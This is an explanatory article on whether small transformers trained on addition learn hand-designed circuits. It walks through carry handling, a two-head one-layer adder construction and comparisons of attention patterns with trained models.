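# Do transformers trained on arithmetic learn the circuits people would design by hand?

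## Adding with a transformer, and what it would mean to match a design

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and predicts the next one. Today's large language models are transformers, and so are the far smaller networks that researchers train only on sums. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A small model has thousands of weights, and a large one has billions. A person can work out weights for addition on paper and prove that they give the right answer, which yields a hand-designed construction. Alternatively, a training procedure can start from random weights and adjust them slightly over many examples until the answers are right. Training rewards correct answers whatever method produces them, so anyone who wants to know how the trained network adds has to look inside it. A small literature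 examines what these networks learn and how closely it resembles the hand-designed construction.

Addition is a useful task for checking the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, even though nobody needs a transformer to add. For most tasks no one knows the correct algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed account of a network's workings is right or merely plausible. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) points out that addition is easier to check because the right answer to any problem can be computed, at least one exact algorithm is known, and so are the inputs that make the task difficult. The paper also notes that a trained model may use a different valid algorithm, and this possibility makes it worth comparing the model with the known one.

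### A sum as a line of tokens

With one token per digit and sign, the problem 653 + 49 = 702 is given to the model as the sequence 6 5 3 + 4 9 =, and the model has to produce 7 0 2. In next-token prediction, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, the program running it appends the highest-scoring one, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. This is awkward for arithmetic because the model can't change an answer digit once it is written.

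Researchers therefore choose the number format carefully. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) combines two common devices. Zero-padding gives both operands (the numbers being added) the same length and fixes the length of the answer, so the line becomes 653 + 049 = 0702. The operands' digits in each column, meaning those with the same place value, are then always n + 1 tokens apart for n-digit numbers, or four tokens apart here. The reversed format writes the answer starting from the units digit, as in 653 + 049 = 2070. Another device, index hints, puts a letter before every digit to name its column, which makes the line twice as long.

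In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) support reversal with two lemmas. An algorithm that writes the top digit first needs access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything. If it writes the units first, each step needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry, the 0 or 1 passed up from the previous column. Reversal makes this simpler rule available, but a model need not learn the columns from the units up. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained on sums of four numbers learn to get the high digits right first in either format.

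All this assumes one token per digit, but many language models put several digits in one token. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares two models that read 147 as three tokens with Llama-3, which reads it as one. Llama-3 must produce all three digits of an answer such as 402 in a single step, so there is no digit order to reverse.

### What happens between the tokens

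In padded and reversed form, the example is 6 5 3 + 0 4 9 = 2 0 7 0. Just before the 7, the model has written 2 and 0 and must produce the hundreds digit. It does this at the position of the latest token, the 0 in the tens column of the answer.

Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes which token it is and usually its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes the rest of the computation as components reading from it and adding their results back. The final vector at a position determines the scores for the next token. The components are either attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, or MLPs, the feedforward parts of the layers, which transform each token's vector separately. Only heads move information between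 positions, so some head must bring the hundreds digits 6 and 0 to the position where the model uses them.

What a head adds at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · C xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at token j, C is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and the Aᵢⱼ are positive weights that sum to 1 over the tokens up to i. The full table of these weights is the attention pattern. To get it, the head computes a "query" vector at position i and a "key" vector at each position j; the better the two match, the larger the weight. In the example a useful head would put half its weight on the 6 and half on the 0 of 049. If C copies a digit's value into one slot of the vector, that slot now holds 3, half the sum, and the MLP can turn a half-sum of 3 into a preference for the digit 6.

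Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head draws from and what it copies are separable. An attention pattern with its weight on the two correct digits shows that the head could be fetching them for addition, but not that C passes on their values or that any later computation uses them.

The answer also needs a 7 rather than a 6, so a carry has to come in. Cho and colleagues wrote out the weights for a single layer with two heads, proving that it can do the whole addition.

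### Three jobs, and the one that causes trouble

Schoolbook addition, in the description of Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, has two tasks: add the digits in each position, and carry a one where necessary. On paper the columns come for free. In a line of tokens they do not, so a transformer has three jobs:

- aligning the digits that belong to the same column;
- adding each pair;
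- passing carries from column to column.

Attention heads align the digits in each column, helped by padding, hints or position labels. Adding two aligned digits is easy because there are only a hundred possible pairs. Carrying is the only step that makes one column depend on another.

The reversed format makes carries easier to work out. Let a and b be the operand digits of a column and s the answer digit already written there. If the column sent a carry upward, a + b − s is 9 or 10; if it didn't, the difference is 0 or −1. In the tens column of the example, 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so a carry goes to the hundreds. The written digit already includes any carry from below, so there is no need to look more than one column down.

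The same sum is harder when written in the ordinary order because of the tens column, where 4 and 5 make 9. A column that adds to 9 produces no carry of its own but passes along any carry it receives. A carry that travels through one or more such columns is called a carry cascade. Baeumel and colleagues use 147 + 255 = 402 to show the difficulty. Changing the last digit of the second operand gives 147 + 251 = 398, so a digit two columns away changes the first digit of the answer from 4 to 3. With a longer run of columns that add to 9, the deciding digit can be any distance away.

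Left-to-right addition is still possible. Quirke and colleagues describe an exact method that gives each column one of three labels: 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. (The units column has no column to its right, so a 9 there counts as 0.) Each U then takes the resolved label of the column to its right, and the other labels stay the same. In 653 + 049, the tens column is U and the units column is 1, so the tens label becomes 1 and the hundreds digit is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. But the model has to resolve every U before it writes its first digit.

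Cascades are also rare, at least in random sums. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives the chance that two random digits in base b produce a carry as (b − 1)/2b, which is 45% in base ten. Only 10 of the 100 digit pairs sum to 9, so the chance that a carry starts in a given column and then passes through the next k columns is 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ, or 4.5% for one column, 0.45% for two and 0.045% for three. Longer numbers don't make the chains much longer. For random binary numbers, where half of all columns pass a carry on, a formula in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) puts the average longest chain in a 1,000-bit sum at a little over nine positions, counting the one where the carry begins. Decimal chains are even shorter because fewer columns pass a carry on.

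Even very high accuracy on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the third job. Baeumel and colleagues describe a rule that looks one column down and guesses when that column sums to 9. On random digits, it gets a given answer digit right 95% of the time. (They report 97.4% because they treat all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely.) All its errors occur when that column sums to 9, where a carry can cascade from further down. This is why Lee and colleagues balance their training data by number of carries, and why Quirke and colleagues modify 60% of theirs to include more of the hard cases.

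### Four degrees of resemblance

If a trained model and a hand-designed construction both add, saying that the model learned the construction could mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last.

The weakest kind of match is **same answers**, where the two agree on every problem in some range. They can do this without using the same method. One network might store the sums of all 1,000,000 pairs of numbers below 1,000 while another adds digit by digit and carries ones, and both would give the same sums. It is also easy to build networks whose methods differ less drastically. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, and two use counting to look for duplicates.

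**Same intermediate quantities** means that both networks compute the same values on the way to the answer. For 653 + 049, these might include a digit sum of 9 in the tens column and a carry of 1 from the units column. The lookup table fails this test. Two networks can pass it and still divide the work differently between layers. Kruthoff describes two-layer models in which the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles carries, whereas a one-layer construction computes both digit sums and carries in its only layer.

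**Same roles for components** closes that gap. It requires that each part of one network can be matched to a part of the other that does the same job and sends its output to matching parts. For example, in both networks one head might fetch the column's digits, another might fetch what decides the carry, and an MLP might combine them. These parts and their connections form a circuit, the subset of a model that carries out the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a network into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its location in the network). Matching intermediate quantities addresses the "what", and matching roles adds much of the "where".

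**Same weights** is the strictest reading, and it can fail for trivial reasons. Swapping the order of an adder's two heads changes its weight tables but none of its outputs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the algebra for this and for a subtler case, in which multiplying a head's query weights by any invertible matrix M and its key weights by the inverse transpose of M leaves the attention pattern unchanged. (Some ways of encoding position allow fewer such changes.) Elhage and colleagues add that one can rotate the whole residual stream without altering the model's behaviour, provided one adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A construction is therefore one of infinitely many equivalent networks, usually the one its author found easiest to write down, and there is no reason to expect training from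 a random start to produce that one. Since a mismatch in raw weights is almost no evidence against resemblance, the disputes worth having are about quantities and roles.

### Three tools

Accuracy tests show whether two adders give the same answers. Comparing how they compute those answers requires examining their internals, and three tools for doing this appear throughout the literature.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, the values its components produce on a given input. For example, Baeumel and colleagues train linear probes to recover each digit of the answer from the network's state while it is still producing the first digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it can't show that the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021)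 built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing what goes wrong. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is a little more defensible, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If ablating one head makes the model get 653 + 049 wrong but doesn't affect 612 + 034 = 646, which needs no carry, the head probably has something to do with carries. A null result is harder to interpret because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one.

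Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one the same component produced on a different input, then compares the new output with a prediction. In an example from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the network computes 17 + 25, but the activations thought to hold the carry come from a run on 30 + 47, where the units digits produce no carry. If those activations do hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. An answer of 32 is much stronger evidence than some other wrong answer, because the hypothesis predicts that specific error. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching from an altered problem into the original tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered problem tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

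## Adders written by hand: how two attention heads can do column addition

Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer adder exists by constructing one. It uses the padded and reversed format, so their running example is written 653 + 049 = 2070. An appendix gives every weight matrix, works through this sum step by step, and bounds the errors that arise because attention is never perfectly sharp.

### Labels that line up the columns

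A transformer usually gets its information about order from position numbers: 1 for the first token, 2 for the second, and so on. These are awkward for addition because the distance between two digits of the same column changes with the length of the operands. Coupled positions, also known as Abacus embeddings, are labels that all digits of a column share. With a start marker in front, the example looks like this:

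| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Hundreds digits have label 3, tens digits 4 and units digits 5. The plus and equals signs have label 6, and the answer's extra leading digit has label 2. The answer starts with its units digit, so its labels count down, and the whole construction relies on the next digit always having a label one lower than the latest token's.

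The labels' exact values don't matter. In training, each sum's labels start at a random number, so the model learns from high labels even when all its training sums are short.

The program that runs the model assigns the labels, using a definition of a column that a person gave it. A head still has to match the labels, but the network doesn't have to learn which digits belong together. A network trained with coupled positions has therefore not discovered columns, even if it lines them up perfectly. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) give the transformer less help by training it to predict the labels too, which also makes the method usable on tasks where the right labels depend on the input.

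### Two heads, two columns

Each token's vector has d entries, each with a known purpose in the construction. Three of the first 17 are filled from the start: the token's digit value (0 for anything that isn't a digit), a flag for the start marker, and a constant 1. The other 14 start at zero. The attention heads write to three of them, and the MLP writes to the remaining 11. Cho and colleagues took this approach from work on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do.

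The rest of the vector encodes position. Each label has a code, which is a binary number written as P entries of +1 or −1. To compare two codes, a head multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is P if the codes are identical and at most P − 2 if they differ in any entry. Every token has two such codes, one for its own label and one for the label above it.

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and will write the hundreds digit next. The latest token is the 0 in the tens column, with label 4.

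One head fetches the digits of the column to be written. Its query is the latest token's own code, and its keys are the "label above" codes, so a token with label 4 matches earlier tokens with label 3. These are the 6 of 653 and the 0 of 049. (The answer's hundreds digit will have label 3 as well, but it doesn't exist yet.)

The other head reads the column just finished. It compares the latest token's own code with each token's own code, so it attends to the tokens labeled 4: the digits 5 and 4, and the answer digit 0, which is the latest token.

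Both heads also attend to the start marker, because the weights give it the same score as a true match. The first head therefore gives a third of its attention each to the start marker, the 6 and the 0. The start marker has a digit value of 0, so multiplying the head's average by 3 gives 6 + 0 = 6. The head for the finished column spreads its attention over four tokens and multiplies its average by 4 to get 5 + 4 + 0 = 9.

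The design needs the start marker because attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds no matching digit still has to put its weight somewhere. In the example, neither operand has a thousands digit, so for that column all the weight goes to the start marker and the head outputs 0, as it should. The start marker's share of the weight also shows when to stop. In the head for the finished column, that share is a third at the equals sign, a quarter at most answer digits, and a half at the last one, where the only other weight is on the digit itself. The MLP turns that half into a signal to end the answer.

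### Why three tokens settle the carry

The head for the finished column gathers the three digits needed for the reversed format's carry test, which follows from how a column adds up.

Let x and y be the operand digits of a finished column, z its answer digit, c the carry that came in and C the carry that goes out. Column addition means that

x + y + c = z + 10C

and therefore

x + y − z = 10C − c.

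Both carries are 0 or 1, so the right-hand side has only four possible values. Without an outgoing carry it is 0 or −1, and with one it is 10 or 9. The two pairs are far apart, so the three digits always settle whether a carry goes out. (They also reveal whether one came in, though the next column has no use for that.)

The answer digit matters only when x + y is 9, in which case it is 0 if a carry came in and 9 if not.

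This method lets a single layer handle a carry cascade. For 999 + 001, the reversed answer is 0001. The units column gives 9 + 1 − 0 = 10, the tens column gives 9 + 0 − 0 = 9, the hundreds column gives 9 again, and the thousands digit is 1. The carry travels through all the columns, but each run of the network follows it for only one step. Because the method relies on the network's own output, one wrong digit corrupts the value used to work out the next carry.

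### From two sums to one digit

The attention layer leaves two numbers in the latest token's vector: the digit sum of the new column, which will be called S, and x + y + z for the finished one. The carry rule needs x + y − z. A head can't do the subtraction, because it applies the same matrix to every token it draws on and combines the results with positive weights. But z is the latest token, so its value is already in the same vector, and the MLP can subtract it twice. It forms

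u = S + (x + y − z)/10 + 0.21.

By the carry equation, the middle term equals C − c/10, so u is the digit sum with the carry included, S + C, plus either 0.21 or 0.11. With sharp enough attention, the error in each head's output stays below 0.1. The constant 0.21 is a safety margin, just large enough to keep u from falling below S + C despite the −c/10 term and the two errors. In the worst case, u lies between S + C and S + C + 0.32.

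What remains is to turn u into a digit. The MLP consists of ReLU neurons, units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. Writing r(v) for the larger of v and 0, eight neurons for each digit k compute

f(u) = 2[r(u − k + ½) − r(u − k) − r(u − k − ½) + r(u − k − 1)]

plus the same four terms with k + 10 in place of k. The result is a curve with two flat-topped bumps. It equals 1 when u is between k and k + 0.5 or between k + 10 and k + 10.5, and it drops to 0 within half a unit on either side. The second bump is how the network discards the ten: 2.21 and 12.21 both select the digit 2. The flat tops also wipe out the attention errors, since any u within the margin gives exactly 1. Ten digits take 80 neurons, and two more detect the end of the answer.

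Here is the whole sum, leaving out the small attention errors:

| Digit to write | Latest token | Digit sum S | x + y − z in the finished column | Carry | u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | = | 3 + 9 = 12 | no digits yet, 0 | 0 | 12.21 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 10.21 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 7.11 | 7 |
| Thousands | 7 | no digits, 0 | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

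This network represents the carry only as a gap between two ranges of x + y − z, which is 0 or −1 without a carry and 9 or 10 with one. No entry holds the carry as a 0 or a 1. A linear probe would still recover it perfectly, because the vector contains both x + y + z and z, and a threshold on a combination of them separates the two ranges. Finding a readable carry in a trained model is therefore equally compatible with this design and with one that computes the carry explicitly and stores it.

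### The length limit, and adding without positions

A sum of two n-digit numbers needs n + 2 labels: one for each column, one for the plus and equals signs, and one for the extra leading digit. P entries of ±1 can spell out 2^P labels. The vector holds two codes and 17 other entries, so d = 2P + 17, and the longest operands the construction can handle have

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, for d of at least 21,

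where the brackets mean rounding down. At d = 21, P is 2, which gives four labels and numbers of at most 2 digits. The running example needs d = 23. At d = 37, P is 10, and the limit is 1,022 digits. Two more entries roughly double the length.

Attention also has to be sharper on longer lines, because there are more non-matching tokens to draw weight away from the matching ones. The construction multiplies all its matching scores by a constant M, so that a matching token outweighs a non-matching one by a factor of at least e^(2M). For a line of N tokens, the proof requires M to be at least ½ ln N + 3, which is about 4.3 for the 13 tokens of the example and about 7.0 for 1,022-digit operands. The required M grows slowly, but if a network's weights are fixed, its attention will eventually not be sharp enough, even if it still has unused labels.

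Without position information, a one-layer transformer can't add numbers of more than one digit. Cho and colleagues prove that such a network predicts the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. For example, 653 + 049 = and 935 + 046 = contain the same six digits and both end with an equals sign, but the first sum is 702 and the second is 981. When nothing marks position, identical tokens have identical vectors, so attention at the equals sign adds up the same vectors with the same weights for both inputs. Everything after attention acts only on the resulting vector, so the network begins both answers with the same digit. With that digit added, the two lines still contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so the next digit matches too, and so on until the network has given both sums the same answer, which must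 be wrong for at least one of them.

Such a network does best by giving the most common sum for each collection of digits. Cho and colleagues counted how often that would be right. The ceiling is 100% for one-digit numbers, where order makes no difference, 33% for two digits, 6.2% for three, 1% for four and 0.13% for five. (The counts in their appendix give a last figure closer to 0.12%.) Reversing the answer doesn't help. Neither do index hints, because the network can't tell what order they are in either.

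The proposition doesn't cover deeper networks. In those, each token draws only on what comes before it, so its vector after the first layer depends on its position and can carry information about order. The proposition also doesn't cover one-layer networks with ordinary position numbers. Cho and colleagues found those hard to train too, but they leave open what such networks can represent.

### Multiplying by a two-digit number

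Cho and colleagues also construct a multiplier for the case where one operand has any length and the other has two digits. It has two layers, with three heads in the first and seven in the second. Their example is 7595 × 79 = 600005. Schoolbook multiplication would work out 7595 × 9 and 7595 × 70 and add them. The construction instead collects all products of digits that belong to the same column:

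| Column | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 × 9 | 45 |
| Tens | 9 × 9 + 5 × 7 | 116 |
| Hundreds | 5 × 9 + 9 × 7 | 108 |
| Thousands | 7 × 9 + 5 × 7 | 98 |
| Ten-thousands | 7 × 7 | 49 |

A total can be as high as 162, so its digits can extend up to two columns to the left. The ten-thousands digit of the answer, for example, comes from adding the 9 of 49, the 9 of 98 and the 1 of 108, which makes 19, plus any carry from the thousands.

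The network finds that carry the same way as in addition, by subtracting the answer digit from the column's sum. In the thousands column, the 8 of 98, the 0 of 108 and the 1 of 116 add up to 9, and the answer digit is 0. The difference of 9 means a carry of 1, so the ten-thousands digit is the last digit of 20, which is 0. The only change from addition is that carries can now be 0, 1 or 2, so a difference of −2 to 0 means no carry, 8 to 10 means a carry of 1, and 18 to 20 means a carry of 2.

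For each answer digit, the network needs five neighbouring digits of the long operand, both digits of the short one, and the answer digit it has just written. The second layer has one head for each of the seven operand digits. In the first layer, two heads flag the units and tens digits of the short operand, and a third marks everything from the multiplication sign onward so that later heads can attend only to the long operand. The long operand can have up to 2^⌊(d − 34)/6⌋ − 3 digits, for d of at least 46. Doubling this length takes six more entries, compared with two for addition, and 1,021 digits require d = 94.

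This proof is looser than the one for addition. It assumes that attention is sharp enough for stray weights to vanish, and it gives no error bounds. It also lets the second layer's MLP have several hidden layers, where a standard transformer has one, though Cho and colleagues believe one would be enough. They also believe that two attention layers are the minimum, because the one-layer models they trained failed even on the training data. Those failures suggest a limit but don't prove that no suitable weights exist.

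### What a construction leaves open

In both designs, the next digit depends on a fixed number of tokens, five for addition and eight for multiplication, however long the operands are. A task that lacks this property can sometimes be rewritten to have it. When many numbers are added at once, for example, each answer digit depends on a digit from every operand. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, have the model write out running totals so that every step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each padded and reversed. A second set of labels numbers the operands and totals so that a head can find the right pair. With this scratchpad, one layer and four heads are enough, and both the length and the number of the operands can grow exponentially with d.

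Golowich and colleagues try to use this property to draw a conclusion about learning. For an idealized class of functions that includes single attention heads, they prove that the function that does best on short sequences also does well on longer ones if each prediction depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. One version of the theorem requires the relevant tokens to be close together, and coupled positions remove that requirement. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, models did better on longer inputs when each prediction depended on fewer tokens. But the theorem only covers the best function in the class and doesn't show that training would find it.

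The hand-written adder shows that one layer with two attention heads can represent column addition with carries, for numbers of over a thousand digits at a modest vector size. When a trained network of that kind gets long sums wrong, the architecture isn't the cause, although the proof leaves out the normalization layers that trained transformers usually have. But the adder is no evidence that training produces these weights, or even this method. People can also write other addition methods into a transformer. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, a 2026 paper on programming weights directly, describes heads that each read one operand digit scaled by its place value (100, 10 or 1), so that a later step can work from the whole sum.

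A deeper network can represent everything the one-layer adder does, since its extra layers can pass the vectors along unchanged. Yet when Cho and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 30 digits, the median six-layer run did slightly worse on longer sums than the median runs with one to five layers. The best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits, so the architecture could represent a general solution, but whether training found one depended partly on chance. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models more easily pick up shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

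The length of the numbers used in training also mattered. One-layer models with four heads, trained on numbers of up to 10 digits, kept their median exact-match accuracy (the share of sums with every digit right) above 95% up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits raised the limit to 135, and training on up to 30 raised it to 200, the longest length tested. The construction works at any length its labels allow, but only if M is large enough, so failures on longer sums don't show that a model learned a different method. Distinguishing a network with the right two heads and slightly blurred attention from one that uses another method requires looking at where the heads attend, because both could get the same accuracy. Cho and colleagues examined the attention in a trained two-head model and report a "striking similarity" to their design.

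## Comparing attention patterns in trained adders with the design

Cho and colleagues report the similarity in a small model they trained for the comparison. Like the hand-written adder, it has one layer and two heads. They trained it on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to five digits, then ran it on 10,000 sums of six-digit numbers and averaged each head's attention pattern over these six-digit sums.

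At each step of the answer, one head attended to the two operand digits of the column about to be written, and the other attended to the two operand digits and the answer digit of the column just finished. Just before the model wrote the 7 in 653 + 049 = 2070, for example, the first head attended to the 6 and 0, and the second to the 5, 4 and 0. The designed heads attend to the same digits. Cho and colleagues conclude that a transformer trained with coupled positions learns digit addition and carry prediction as two separate components.

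Comparing attention patterns makes sense because the weights can't be compared directly. The trained model's vectors have 512 entries, while the design needs only 23 for six-digit numbers. The trained model also has normalization layers, which the design lacks, and its MLP has 2,048 hidden units of a different type from the design's 82. Attention patterns don't depend on these sizes, and rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged.

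Cho and colleagues judged the match by eye. They show the trained patterns as heat maps and the designed ones as tables of weights, and neither the main text nor the appendices on addition give a numerical score for the match. Their discussion also leaves out the start marker, which the design uses to determine when to stop, so the match they describe covers only the digits.

The model in the comparison also differs from the models that added 200-digit numbers. It had two heads, while they had four or eight, and its 17 position labels limited it to operands of at most 15 digits. Cho and colleagues did train another one-layer, two-head model on numbers of up to 160 digits, and it performed well on 500-digit sums. A network of the design's shape can therefore learn a method that extends to long numbers, but Cho and colleagues don't show that model's attention patterns.

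### How much the labels supply

With coupled positions, any head that matches labels will produce a tidy attention pattern because of how the labels are assigned. Just before the 7, each label belongs to two or three of the tokens written so far, so a head that picks out one label attends to two or three tokens, whatever it does with them.

The shared labels may also explain why the carry head attends to a third token. The answer digit has the same label as the two operand digits above it, so a head that attends to that label attends to all three. The head doesn't need to fetch the answer digit, because its value is already in the latest token's vector. In their follow-up on sums of many numbers, Cho and colleagues design a carry head that fetches only the two digits being added, and the MLP subtracts the answer digit once instead of twice. Both designs do the same arithmetic with different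 attention patterns, so attention to the third token reveals little about how a trained model computes the carry.

Training still had to find the right two columns and divide them between the heads. The choice of columns is partly forced, since the next digit depends on the new column and on a carry that can be worked out from the finished column. The division between heads is less forced. The digit to write depends on S + (x + y − z)/10, where S is the digit sum of the new column and x, y and z are the digits of the finished one. In principle, a single head could collect nearly all of this by giving each digit in the new column ten times the weight of each digit in the finished one, leaving the MLP to correct only for z. The split between two heads is therefore the most informative part of the match.

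Experiments with other position methods show that one-layer models depend heavily on the labels. Without position information, or with ordinary position numbers, these models barely train. Index hints also name each digit's column, but in a separate token, and one-layer models with hints had a training accuracy near zero. To find a digit by its hint, a head needs both in the same vector, and putting them there takes an earlier layer. Six-layer models could use the hints, but only for numbers of up to about 50 digits, and they failed completely at 70. The trained one-layer adders thus rely on the same input as the design, but a person did the first of the three jobs, aligning the columns.

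Changes to the number format give some further support to the idea that one-layer models use the designed carry test, which needs the answer digit of the next lower column. These models added long numbers almost perfectly when Cho and colleagues padded the operands and reversed the answer. Without reversal, accuracy slipped even at the training lengths, as expected if they use this test. Six-layer models with eight heads, however, did better without padding and reversal. This and their slightly worse results on long sums in the padded and reversed format suggest that the deeper models often learn another method.

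The effect of training length is harder to interpret. One-layer models trained on longer numbers also handled longer sums, but perhaps all of them have the designed heads and differ only in the length at which the attention blurs or the MLP fails. Attention patterns recorded at the length where each model starts to fail would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published patterns come from six-digit sums.

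### Similar heads in other models

The follow-up includes its own comparison, again by eye. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, four-head model to write out running totals for sums of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then averaged its attention over 1,000 sums of eleven 11-digit numbers. At most steps, each head attended to one digit from the operands and one from the running totals. This matches the designed heads that fetch digits, but not the designed head that detects the end of a running total. That head attends to the next column in every operand and every total so far, so it attends to more tokens as the line grows. Cho and colleagues don't describe a head like this in the trained model.

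They also varied the number of heads. One-layer models with four heads, as in the design, did well, but those with two failed as soon as the operands were longer than in training. Models with two layers of two heads each did better than either, with a median accuracy of at least 90% for every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Four heads in a single layer is therefore one of several arrangements that work.

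For contrast, they mapped a six-layer model trained without running totals or coupled positions. The model used FIRE, which encodes the distance between tokens. At each step of the answer it attended to eleven digits, one from each operand, so training can line up columns without coupled positions. But models without running totals got almost no sums right outside their training range, which excludes sums of eleven 11-digit numbers. A model can evidently attend to the digits it needs and still get the answer wrong.

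*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a one-layer model trained on five-digit sums with the answer in ordinary order. One head handles the digit sum and another handles the incoming carry. This model doesn't need shared labels because all the operands have the same length, so a digit's position in the sequence determines its column. Cho and colleagues point to a comparable division in a three-head model by Quirke and Barez.

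This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues chose the number of heads that gave the clearest separation. The model also can't be using the hand-written method, because it produces the top digit first and so can't read carries off finished columns. Each of its heads covers only three adjacent digits, which Qiu and colleagues note is too few for cascading carries. The training loss was noisiest on sums where a column both receives a carry and passes one on. Such a model could still score well on random digits, because long cascades are rare.

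### Putting a number on the match

A numerical score would be easy to compute. The table's first row shows the designed attention weights, just before the 7, of the head that fetches the new column. The second row, for a trained head, is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
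| Invented head | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The invented head puts 0.20 + 0.33 + 0.31 = 84% of its attention on the three designed tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over all eleven tokens would put 3/11, or 27%, on them. On a scale where this chance level is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the invented head scores

(0.84 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.78.

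With coupled positions, uniform attention is too easy a baseline to beat. A fairer baseline is a head that matches labels perfectly but chooses which label to match at random. At this point it has four labels to choose from, excluding the start marker's. The right label gives a share of 100%, and each of the others gives only the start marker's share, which is a quarter or a third. The average is 46%, and against that baseline the score falls to 0.70.

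The share also doesn't depend on how the weight is divided among the designed tokens. If the invented head put 0.60 on the 6 and 0.04 on the 0, it would still have 84% on the designed tokens, but it would no longer be adding two digits. Summing the smaller of the designed and observed weights for each token detects this imbalance. This overlap is 84% for the row in the table and 57% for the lopsided one.

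### What attention weights leave out

A score should be computed for each sum and then averaged. In the design, attention depends only on the labels and the start marker, never on the digits, so all sums of the same length have the same pattern. Averaged attention can't show whether this holds for a trained head. Cho and colleagues also set average weights below 0.01 to zero in their heat maps. Suppose a head moved all its attention to some other token, but only when a carry from one particular column passed through the next two. On random digits this would add less than 0.005 to that token's average, so the change would not appear in the heat map. Addition methods differ most on these cascades, so cascades need a separate score.

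Even a perfect score on every sum would not show what the head copies. A trained head with the designed pattern might copy only whether each digit is at least 5, not its value. A token's contribution to the output also depends on the length of its copied vector. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a copied vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 1 to the output, while one with a weight of 0.90 and a copied vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length only 0.09.

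The design itself puts attention weight on tokens that contribute nothing. At the equals sign, before any column is finished, the carry head divides its attention equally between the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign. All three have a digit value of 0, so the head adds nothing to the carry calculation. From the attention pattern alone, the head would appear to search for operators.

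### Different patterns for the same task

Networks that do a task equally well can have very different attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for strings of balanced brackets of several types, where [()] is allowed and ([)] is not. Predicting a closing bracket requires knowing the last unmatched open bracket. Earlier researchers had found trained heads that attend to that bracket, and others had supported this finding with a mathematical analysis. The evidence that trained networks matched the expected design was much like the evidence for adders.

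Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. Let u(open) and u(close) be what the two brackets of a matched pair contribute to the second layer's attention output, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Under mild conditions, perfect prediction at every length requires

u(open) + u(close) = 0.

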